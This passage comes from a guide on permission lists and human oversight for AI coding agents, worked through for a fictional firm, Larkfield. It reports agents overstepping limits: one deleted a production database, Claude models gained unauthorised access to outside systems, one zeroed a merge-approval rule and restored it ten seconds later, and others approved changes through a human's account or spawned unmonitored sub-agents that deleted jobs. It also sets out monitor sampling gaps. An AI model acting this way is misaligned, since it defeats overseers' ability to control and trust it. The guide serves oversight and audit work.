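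| The agent's account was the only record | A record that staff check against the database | Nothing that Fortune reported |
| Lemkin relied on the agent's advice about recovery | A restore procedure that staff have tested | Better tools for restoring data |

Separating the databases is the most important of these remedies, because it works even if the others fail. If the agent's credential had worked only on the development database, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Replit also chose to make the separation automatic, which is safer than leaving each user to set it up.

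Amp, by contrast, argues that backups reduce the damage from database mistakes to near zero, and that planning for errors works better than trying to prevent them all. Lemkin's recovery of his data partly supports this. But backups can't recall leaked records or messages an agent has already sent, so those actions still need access controls.

### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

NIST's guidance on agent identity is unfinished. From February to April 2026, the agency took comments on its concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The paper lists software development and deployment as a possible test case and describes plans for a practice guide with worked examples. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens, which are digital credentials. In October,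 the agency continued its series of blog posts with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, summarizes the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) A company that wants to act now can use the existing standards that the concept paper lists. One is OAuth, which lets a service issue an agent a limited token so that the agent doesn't need a user's password. Another is SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own identities.

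OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It gives three causes: tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and too little human approval. A permission list mainly addresses the last two, and a company can address the first by removing tools that no entry requires.

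### From the list to the configuration, and back

A company can write its configuration from the list. The table shows how Larkfield could do this for five entries.

| Entry | Setting | What the setting can't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Merge into production code: one human | The repository requires the code owner's approval | That the owner reads the change |
| Launch a run of 100 GPU-hours or more: two humans | The scheduler requires approval from two roles | That the two people decide separately |
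| Launch a smaller run: no review | The scheduler limits the size of each run and each team's weekly total | Extra review for a change to the reward, unless the scheduler can detect one |
| Start further agents: automated reviewer | The agent tool sends each request to the reviewer | That the reviewer catches every problem |
| Change permissions: prohibited | No agent has a credential for it, and a deny rule blocks attempts | That no other service makes the change for the agent |

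Tools have fewer levels than the list, so some of the list's detail is lost. In a tool with only allow, ask and deny, "no review" and "logged and sampled" both become "allow", while "one human" and "two humans" both become "ask". The company has to enforce these differences somewhere else, such as in the repository.

A central policy service reduces the work of writing the same rule for several tools. Amp's agent, for example, can send each proposed action to Open Policy Agent, a program that stores access rules in one place and returns a decision. The company must also decide what happens if the service fails. Amp's sample script prompts the user, while GitLab's system withholds every tool.

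The company can also compile the list from existing settings. This is quicker for a company that already has many agents, and it finds permissions that everyone has forgotten. But settings rarely include an owner, a reason or an expiry date, and they don't show whether someone granted a permission deliberately or by accident. If they record only what is allowed, they also don't show whether an unlisted action is banned or was overlooked. A list compiled this way is a first draft, and someone still has to decide whether each permission should exist.

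Once the list exists, it is better to write the configuration from it, because the company then makes each decision before it takes effect. Each of OpenAI's sample command rules includes a written justification. Larkfield could similarly put the number of the relevant list entry next to every setting. Staff who found a setting without a number would then know that it was either a mistake or a decision nobody had written down.

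## Check whether practice follows the list

Larkfield's list requires an engineer to approve every production merge, but it doesn't show whether an engineer actually does. This gap between policy and practice is the most serious limitation that Chan and colleagues name, because a list looks the same whether or not people follow it.

### Three failures and a test for each

Practice can depart from the list in three ways. An agent may have excess access, meaning it can do something the list forbids or reserves for people. People may skip a review that the list requires, or they may give an empty review, approving the action without examining it.

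| Failure | Example | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess access | An agent can change permissions through an old administrator login | Compare each credential's rights with the entries, then try the forbidden actions | Credentials that nobody knows about |
| Skipped review | An agent merges a change that nobody approved | Take each merge in the log and look for a valid approval | Actions outside the log, and approvals an agent gave through a person's account |
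| Empty review | An engineer approves 900 changed lines after 20 seconds | Sample approvals for time spent and changes requested | Reviewers who take their time but understand little |

It makes sense to test access first, because an agent with too much access may be able to change the logs or the approval rule that the other tests depend on.

### Compare access with the entries

Staff can find excess access by exporting the rights attached to every credential an agent can use and looking for any that the list doesn't include. They should then try some forbidden actions from inside the agent's environment, using a harmless target such as an empty test repository, because the agent's actual access may differ from what they intended.

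Anthropic had this problem in its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, an incident in April went undetected for about three months. Another, from January, came to light only in August.

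Trying to open an outside web page at the start of each test would have revealed the internet connection in seconds. Searching the records afterwards was much harder. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but missed the set that contained the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other incidents as severe.

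Staff also need the history of the settings, because an agent may have a permission only briefly. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead and agents worked through people's GitHub accounts. Manji's account could approve changes, merge them and alter the approval rule. On 29 September, an agent used a script to set the number of required approvals to zero, merge one change and restore the rule ten seconds later. Someone who checked the settings once that day, at a random time, would have had about a 1 in 8,640 chance of noticing.

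Written instructions did little to limit what these agents could do. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but technical controls fully enforced only three, and 35 existed only as text.

### Compare logs with required approvals

To find skipped reviews, staff should start with the merges, not the approvals, because a list of approvals won't include a merge that never had one. Manji wrote a program that checks three things about each merge:

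1. An account other than the author's approved the final version of the change.
2. That approval came before the merge, and nobody had withdrawn or replaced it by then.
3. The required tests started, finished and passed on the same version before the merge.

The program needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub to check 786 pull requests, so a company could run a similar one every night. The results for Bashi AI, leaving out routine updates by a bot, were:

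| Period in 2026 | Merges | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the team worked under the approval rule (to 27 September) | 391 | 103 |
| Transition (28 September to 2 October) | 59 | 41 |
| Rule in force, merges into the main code (3 to 16 October) | 263 | 263 |

Of the 18 merges that failed during the transition, 14 received approval only afterwards and four never did. The team's change log wasn't reliable. On 1 October, a merge script recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they hadn't, because it read an overall status instead of the result of the required test. Staff should take evidence from the repository's records, not from a log that an agent's tools write.

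The perfect result in the last row includes merges that an agent decided to approve. For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent submitted from Manji's account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes it made the decision itself, but Manji kept no record of which. The other 192 merges may include similar cases, but Manji had no transcripts from the other engineers' computers to check.

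Manji's study covers one startup with a three-person engineering team, and Manji also directed the agents. But the same problem can arise wherever agents use people's accounts. On a permission list, those 71 merges would come under "one human", and checking the log would appear to confirm it. Manji recommends counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

Many teams couldn't make this comparison for other kinds of action, because they don't keep the records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

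### The unlogged agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a case in which logs were missing. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring didn't cover that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off. These agents weren't monitored either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

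Staff found out about the agents through the deletion, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thinks that the agent meant to remove its own jobs and deleted the others by accident, but the company has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

Comparing a permission list with the agent logs would have shown nothing wrong, because these agents' actions weren't in the logs. Comparing the logs with the cluster's own job records might have revealed jobs that an agent started or deleted without a matching log entry. If the permission list had included an entry for starting further agents, staff would also have had a reason to search old instructions for anything that switched off permission checks. None of these checks would have shown what the agent was trying to do.

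Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. But the company admits that its monitoring of sensitive clusters "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" (quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Monitoring may also check only a small share of the activity it covers. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads the prompt and the response, checks 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal tool-use traffic, according to rud.is. At the lower rate, a single harmful response has a one in 500 chance of being checked. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but its findings arrive around 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. By then, the agent's change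 may already be in the shared code. A company that relies on monitoring should include the sampling rate and the delay in its permission list.

Such things are hard for outsiders to check from documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that studies risks from AI, is based only on the report itself. Direct testing can reveal more. Earlier that year, someone from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

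### Sample the approvals

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it can leave the same record as one who reads it carefully, so staff have to look at individual approvals. Larkfield could pick 50 at random each quarter and note, for each one, the size of the change, how long the reviewer had it open, and whether the reviewer commented or asked for changes.

A very quick approval can be reasonable. GitHub can cancel an approval when someone adds to the change, and this happened 106 times at Bashi AI after the approval rule took effect. In 29 of those cases, the addition only brought the change up to date with the main code. One engineer told Manji that reapproving unchanged work took "close to zero effort". Larkfield should leave these repeat approvals out of its sample. It also shouldn't treat the time from opening a pull request to approving it as reading time, because it includes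 waiting and sometimes further work on the change.

The rate of requested changes is also ambiguous, because a low rate could mean careless reviewers or good agents. At Bashi AI, the rate rose from 2.7% of pull requests to 5.2% after the team began working under the rule, which shows that some reviewers objected but not how closely anyone read.

A company can distinguish the two by planting known faults in a few test changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. The fraction caught also gives an estimate of q, the chance that a reviewer catches a problem, which is used in the rule for when review is worthwhile. Chan and colleagues propose a harder test, in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert the research and checks whether its oversight would catch the attempt.

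Staff can also ask reviewers what they checked. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One ran a test five times, and it failed three times, although the automatic checks had passed. This evidence comes from only two people, and Manji was their manager, but the question takes little time to ask.

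### How people approve actions in practice

Larkfield should sample approvals of commands separately from approvals of code, because people who are careful with code may be less careful with commands. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

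These answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate or suspicious. Approving an action without close review can be sensible if the action is familiar and harmless. That reasoning applies less to letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% of respondents often approved without looking closely.

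The survey also suggests that an agent's autonomy depends more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. A permission list sets the level of review for each action, but if engineers follow their own habits instead, they may treat the same entry very differently. Larkfield should therefore sample some approvals from every reviewer.

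Anthropic's February 2026 study used records from Claude Code instead of a survey. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on the study.

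Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it work and intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, and 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they worked this way. But they intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed too much. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Watching is also a poor substitute for approval when an action takes less than a second and nobody can undo it.

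The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean users became less careful. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that some users may have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. Now that auto mode is the default, the same measurement would mean something different. The study also doesn't show how many of those sessions included an action for which an employer required human approval, the number that matters for a permission list.

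### Comments per line of code

A company can also look for signs that reviewers are paying less attention over time. Bodkin and colleagues did this for open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. They counted the comments people wrote per 1,000 changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By the later period, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the others.

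The share of pull requests that people reviewed at all was more stable. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The share was much lower, falling below 30% at its lowest point, for the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation.

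Comments per line may have fallen because reviewers were doing about as much work as before on far more code, rather than because they became careless. Over the same period, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level, close to what the researchers found. The comparison is rough because it sets a median against a pooled rate. If this explanation is right, each line still got less attention, but telling reviewers to try harder wouldn't solve the problem.

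Comments are also an imperfect sign of reading, since a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say. With high-volume accounts excluded, only 20% to 26% of pull requests had any comments on specific lines. Some of the pull requests without traces of AI probably contained AI-written code too, and companies may review code differently from open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason to investigate, not as proof that understanding has declined. Faults that reviewers missed are better evidence, but they are discovered later.

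Larkfield could calculate each team's rate every month. If one team's rate halved while the amount of code stayed the same, Larkfield should sample that team's approvals first.

### How exceptions accumulate

Practice can move away from the list even if every decision along the way is reasonable. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the analysis behind Help Net Security's report, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply safety methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI company whose agents write code.

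Carlucci and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. These decisions have the same causes, including the wish to work faster, alert fatigue and growing trust in the agents. The controls therefore weaken together, and a mistake that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. They worked from public documents and didn't observe this drift at a real company.

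The number of open exceptions depends on how many the company grants and how long each one lasts. If Larkfield grants four a month and each lasts six months, it will eventually have 24 open at any time. If each lasts two weeks, it will have about two.

A forgotten exception can last a long time if it also turns off the logging that would reveal it. At Anthropic, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons for outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted eleven months and involved roughly 50,000 people. The setting also switched off logging, so the log of blocked or suspicious requests would not have shown the problem. The setting affected a filter on conversations, not a review of an agent's actions, but an exception on a permission list could fail in the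 same way.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at the number and age of exceptions. Larkfield could also report what share of actions the exceptions cover and which agents have more than one, because exceptions can be more dangerous in combination. An agent that runs without logs is harder to control if it can also skip its permission checks, as on Anthropic's cluster. Staff also have to search the tools' settings for undeclared exceptions, such as the rules at OpenAI that let agents run any Python command.

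Someone has to be responsible for this work. Carlucci and colleagues studied public documents and found no named role responsible for keeping access policies up to date, although companies may have one they don't disclose.

### When the agent explains its own work

A reviewer can spend plenty of time on a change and still not judge it independently. Agents usually submit their code with an explanation of what it does and why. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads this explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, instead of working out what the code does. They think this affects careful reviewers too.

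Suppose an agent describes a change as a fix for rounding errors on invoices, but the change also removes the limit on refunds. The engineer checks the rounding, finds it correct and approves the change without noticing that the limit is gone. The log still shows a long review by the right person.

Using other agents to help with review can cause a similar problem. One engineer at Bashi AI had agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked their findings before posting them. Manji points out that someone who works this way checks what the agents found and may miss what they missed. If agents also write the tests, the tests used to judge later work can omit the same things.

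Larkfield could show reviewers the change before the agent's explanation and ask them to describe it in one sentence, in their own words. To measure how much the explanations affect reviews, it could also plant faults in test changes and hide the explanation from half the reviewers. Carlucci and colleagues don't measure this effect, so a company shouldn't assume it is large. If both groups caught about the same share of the faults, Larkfield could keep the explanations, which probably save time.

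### Comprehension audits

Times, comments and logs are only indirect evidence of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors test understanding directly through interviews.

The auditors choose which work to audit and prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so the team can't study for it. Contributors must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they reached their decisions. They must also be familiar with the results, but they don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. The knowledge can be divided among the contributors, as long as at least one of them knows each important part.

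At Larkfield, an auditor might ask why the agent rewrote the billing calculation, which other programs depend on it, and what happens if a customer changes currency mid-month. A single critical gap fails the work and pauses the releases that depend on it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything.

The audits would take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training and giving them access. Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. If the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at finding problems.

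One objection is that auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company can't choose the auditor, but no such system exists. Another objection is that the audits could make scapegoats of engineers who never had time to understand what their agents produced. The proposal forbids punishing individuals for a failed audit, but this protection may be hard to maintain because colleagues will know whose work delayed a release.

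A more basic objection is that human understanding may be unnecessary if automated reviewers catch more mistakes than people do. Bodkin and colleagues reply that until someone has shown that AI review is adequate, it can't replace human understanding. Their argument is strongest for work such as changing a model's reward and much weaker for editing a help page.

A company of Larkfield's size could therefore limit the audits to its most consequential entries and use an engineer from another team as the auditor. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, one audit a month would have a 90% chance of finding a failure within nine months. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance would take nearly four years.

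## Estimate how much oversight the list calls for

Larkfield's list requires one person to approve every production merge, but it doesn't show whether that means six approvals a week or 600. To estimate how much oversight the list calls for, the company also needs to know how often each action occurs, how serious a failure would be and how reliable the agents are.

Larkfield can use the counts to work out the review workload, which is the staff hours that the review levels take up. It needs all three to judge oversight demand, which is how much oversight the work needs. Workload and demand can move in opposite directions, so it should estimate both.

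### One week's review workload

The workload is a sum over all the actions on the list:

review workload = sum of (weekly count × share reviewed × reviewers × time per review)

An ordinary week at Larkfield looks like this:

| Action | Weekly count | Share reviewed | Reviewers | Minutes per review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge into production code | 600 | 100% | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Deploy to production | 120 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 20 |
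| Launch a large training run | 5 | 100% | 2 | 60 | 10 |
| Access sensitive data | 50 | 100% | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | | | | | 235 |

Small training runs and starting further agents add no review hours, because no person reviews them. If each of the 40 engineers can spend five hours a week on review, Larkfield has 200 hours a week, which is 35 fewer than the list requires.

Reviewers would probably make up the difference by reading faster, while the list stayed the same. The other three actions take 35 hours, which leaves 165 hours for merges, or 16.5 minutes per merge instead of 20.

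The total also doesn't show who does the work. Only the release manager on duty can approve deployments, so that person would spend 20 of the 235 hours, or half the week, on approvals. Larkfield should therefore compare workload with capacity for each role as well as for the whole company.

Five hours per engineer is a fairly cautious assumption. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. At that rate, Larkfield would have 240 to 400 hours of review time a week. But the median for all the company's engineers may be lower, because the survey recruited people who had recently commented in its code repositories. Developers would also prefer to do much less review. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck,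 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time reviewing code. In a 40-hour week that is 2.8 hours each, or 112 hours for Larkfield.

The time per review is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on what the company means by a review, and many companies haven't decided. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding a problem. A company without a standard can only measure how long its reviewers take now, and if they are rushing, the formula will underestimate the oversight the list requires.

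### When the volume doubles

If every count in the table doubled, the workload would be 470 hours, and Larkfield has 200. The three actions other than merges would take 70 of those hours, leaving 130 for 1,200 merges, or six and a half minutes each. Approving deployments would take all of the release manager's time.

Some companies have already seen growth like this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from the software vendor Faros AI. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request grew by 154%, and review time rose by 91%. That time may include waiting as well as reading, but larger changes take longer to read. Houck reports that developers at Meta made 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and that the number of lines in each change rose by 106%.

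The 470-hour estimate is therefore probably too low, because it assumes that each merge still takes 20 minutes to review. If each one took 40, the 1,200 merges alone would need 800 hours. Larkfield should remeasure the time per review whenever the size of its changes shifts.

Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues described the likely result. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Asked about thoroughness, 47% said they now more often settled for a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. About 9% of the people invited took part, and those who struggle with reviews may have been more willing to respond.

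### Send most merges to an automated reviewer

Larkfield could return to the original volumes and let an automated reviewer approve 70% of merges. People would then review 180 merges a week, which would take 60 hours, and the total workload would fall from 235 hours to 95. The company would have 105 hours to spare, but people would no longer review the other 420 merges each week.

Oversight demand wouldn't fall, because the agents would still submit the same 600 changes a week with the same faults, whoever reviewed them. Chan and colleagues give no unit for demand, but a rough stand-in is the average loss the changes would cause without review. In the earlier merge example, one merge in 500 causes harm, at an average loss of $50,000, so 600 merges would cause an average loss of $60,000 a week.

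The loss that gets past review does change. Suppose a person catches 60% of harmful merges and the automated reviewer catches half.

| Who reviews the merges | Human hours on merges | Average weekly loss that gets past review |
|---|---|---|
| People review all 600 | 200 | $24,000 |
| People review a random 180 | 60 | $28,200 |
| People review the riskiest 180 | 60 | $25,200 |

The last row assumes that the riskiest 180 merges account for 80% of the possible loss. Larkfield could then save 140 hours a week for an extra $1,200 of average loss, which looks worthwhile. The change might even reduce the loss, because having people review everything lets through $30,000 of loss a week if overloaded reviewers catch only half of the harmful merges.

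The dollar figures don't account for understanding, which Chan and colleagues include in their definition of oversight. After a year, the automated reviewer would have approved almost 22,000 changes that engineers may not have read. Engineers might then review the riskiest merges less well because they would know less about the surrounding code.

The spare hours could also lead to more merges. If people review 30% of merges, each additional merge takes an average of six minutes of human time, so 105 hours would cover another 1,050 merges a week. Larkfield would still be within its review capacity, but the agents would submit an average of 3.3 harmful merges a week instead of 1.2. Some of the time would be better spent rereading changes that the automated reviewer approved. Rereading 5% of those 420 changes would take seven hours.

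Workload can also increase without an increase in demand. If Larkfield required two people to approve every help-page correction, reviews would take more staff time, even though the corrections would be no more dangerous.

Buying an automated reviewer doesn't save these hours by itself. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of developers' use of AI review and exposure to it, and found that none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because those with the most reviews were most likely to try it. Most seem to have used it alongside their own reading, as 79% used it to understand a pull request and only 23% let it post comments automatically. Larkfield's saving comes from dropping the rule that a person must approve each merge, so it should record the change as a looser default, not a more efficient version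 of the old one.

### Do better agents need less oversight?

A permission list doesn't show how reliable the agents are. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even where AI systems may take high-stakes actions, demand for oversight could be lower if the systems are much more reliable than people. Two companies could have identical lists that let agents merge without review. If one company's agents cause harm once in 500 merges and the other's once in 50,000, the first company needs far more oversight.

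This objection is correct, so outsiders shouldn't rank companies by how permissive their lists are. But it is about the risk of each action, and agents may take many more actions than people did. Suppose Larkfield's engineers used to merge 150 changes a week by hand, and one in 300 caused harm, or one every two weeks. The agents are more reliable, at one in 500, but they merge 600 changes a week, so they cause more than one harmful merge a week. To bring the total back to its old level, they would have to improve to one in 1,200.

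Wider permissions also make each failure more serious, because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it reaches customers. Better reliability offsets this only if the most serious failures become less frequent, and those are the failures with the least data.

There is good evidence that agents are becoming more capable. Anthropic says that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, compared with about 26% six months earlier. However, another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded, partly by whether the user needed to make corrections. If staff checked less, they would make fewer corrections, and the measured success rate could rise even if the work didn't improve.

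Success rates can also depend on people's help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents have become more successful at most kinds of research task. But over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may only have clarified the request, but success rates achieved with people steering the agents are still weak evidence of how the agents would perform alone.

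### What would justify a looser default

A low defect count can mean that the agents make few mistakes or that nobody finds them. Suppose two teams each have 20 harmful changes among 1,000 merges. The first team's reviewers work carefully, catch 60% of them and record 12 defects, while the second team's reviewers only glance at the changes, catch 5% and record one. The second team's agents would seem twelve times as reliable, and its manager might use that figure to argue for even less review.

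Planted faults can help correct for this. If the second team's reviewers catch two of 40 planted faults, they probably miss about 95% of real ones too, so one recorded defect suggests around 20 in all. The estimate is very rough because it rests on so few cases, but it is enough to show that the team shouldn't relax its default review level.

Defects that reach customers are another check, though a late one. If customers usually notice billing faults when their monthly invoice arrives, three weeks without complaints is little evidence that billing works. Chan and colleagues also point out that existing tests and monitoring may be better at catching the kinds of errors people make than those AI systems make.

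The best evidence for relaxing a default would come from carefully reviewing, a second time, a random sample of the same kind of action taken by the same model in the same environment. Suppose Larkfield wants to stop reviewing help-page corrections. Engineers thoroughly reread 300 of them, without knowing what the first reviewer decided, and find no harmful ones. The true rate of harmful corrections is then below 1%, at 95% confidence. Even at 1%, with an average loss of $500, a reviewer who catches 60% of problems would prevent only $3 of loss per correction. Almost any review costs more than that, so Larkfield can relax the default.

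The same result wouldn't justify dropping review for billing changes. At a 1% rate and an average loss of $50,000, each review would still prevent an average of $300 in losses. Larkfield would need a much larger sample to show that it could do without review, and it would learn little from that sample about failures that affect many merges at once.

Comparing defect rates between existing groups of merges can mislead. If 3% of the merges that people review have defects, compared with 1% of those the automated reviewer handles, people may be getting the harder changes. Larkfield could instead randomly assign eligible merges to human or automated review, then have engineers reread a sample from both groups. It should start with merges where mistakes are easy to reverse.

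### Three metrics to read beside the list

Chan and colleagues propose three other metrics that cover much of what a permission list leaves out.

Metric #7 is the staff survey about AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run. For each decision, staff would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents, raised concerns that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI system was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could add the survey to the forms that staff already complete when they approve a large run.

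The survey measures how people use agents, which can differ from the policy recorded in the list. If an agent recommended all five of this week's large runs at Larkfield and both approvers accepted every recommendation unchanged, the agent had far more influence than the list entry suggests. The approvers might have had good reasons to agree, but the survey can't show this because it doesn't measure the quality of decisions. They might also understate the agent's role in their survey answers to protect their reputations.

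Larkfield can also use the weekly counts to find permissions that the agents hardly use, if the logs distinguish agents from people. These permissions add little to the demand for oversight for now, and Larkfield could withdraw them before someone comes to rely on them.

Metric #9 tracks defects in work that AI systems produce. The company would take random samples of pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, it would record what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with that review, what defects people found, when they found them and how serious they were. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, demand for oversight has probably risen. If the level of review has also changed, the company can't tell whether the agents or the reviewers got worse.

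This is the most useful of the three for setting defaults, but it takes the most work. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate, partly because people and AI systems often write different parts of the same change. Experts may also disagree about what counts as a defect in a research result, even when they would agree about a bug.

Metric #10 counts incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the company's work, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. The company would record how it detected each attempt, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and whether the agent seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. Defect counts alone might not distinguish an agent that broke a test by accident from one that disabled it to hide a failure. But some agents may evade detection, so the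 true number could be much higher than the recorded one.

Larkfield could read the metrics together each quarter. The table gives some possible results.

| What Larkfield sees | What it may mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers accept more AI recommendations, and defects in experiment analyses rise | People rely more on agents that make more mistakes | Make approvers record their own reasons, and recheck recent decisions |
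| Defects fall, and so does the share of merges that people review | The agents improved, or fewer people are looking | Reread a random sample carefully |
| Subversion incidents double after monitoring expands | More attempts, better detection or both | Compare incidents per 1,000 monitored sessions |
| The list, the counts and the defect rate stay the same, but the agents move to payment code | Each failure now costs more | Split the entry and set a stricter default for payments |

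Chan and colleagues say that a combination like the first row, with more use of AI in high-stakes decisions and more defects, could be cause for significant concern. Either change alone has less worrying explanations.

### Whether a number should trigger a change

A company that collects these figures still has to decide what to do about them. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published metrics on research automation would trigger limits. One of the three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, so a company could in principle tie a limit to a figure of this kind.

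Companies set capability thresholds for their models. OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" level for models that would help its researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against the researchers' 2024 baseline. Such a threshold can prompt a company to add safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether the company's reviewers can keep up.

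One argument against numerical thresholds is that any precise number may have little to do with the actual danger. A researcher made this point about red lines for automated AI research in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Staff may also manipulate the number, for instance by splitting one merge into several so that each review looks more thorough. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, so there may be less opportunity to respond by the time a figure looks alarming.

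These are good reasons not to let one number decide everything, but a company without thresholds can explain away each bad quarter. The workload limit is also less arbitrary than most, because if the list calls for more hours than the reviewers have, either work will wait or people will review it less carefully than the company intended. Larkfield could require a decision whenever the workload exceeds capacity, for the company or for any one role, two weeks in a row. Management would then have to add reviewers, slow the agents down or openly loosen a particular entry. The formula shows how much to slow the agents. With 165 hours a week available for merges at 20 minutes each, they could merge at most 495 changes a week.

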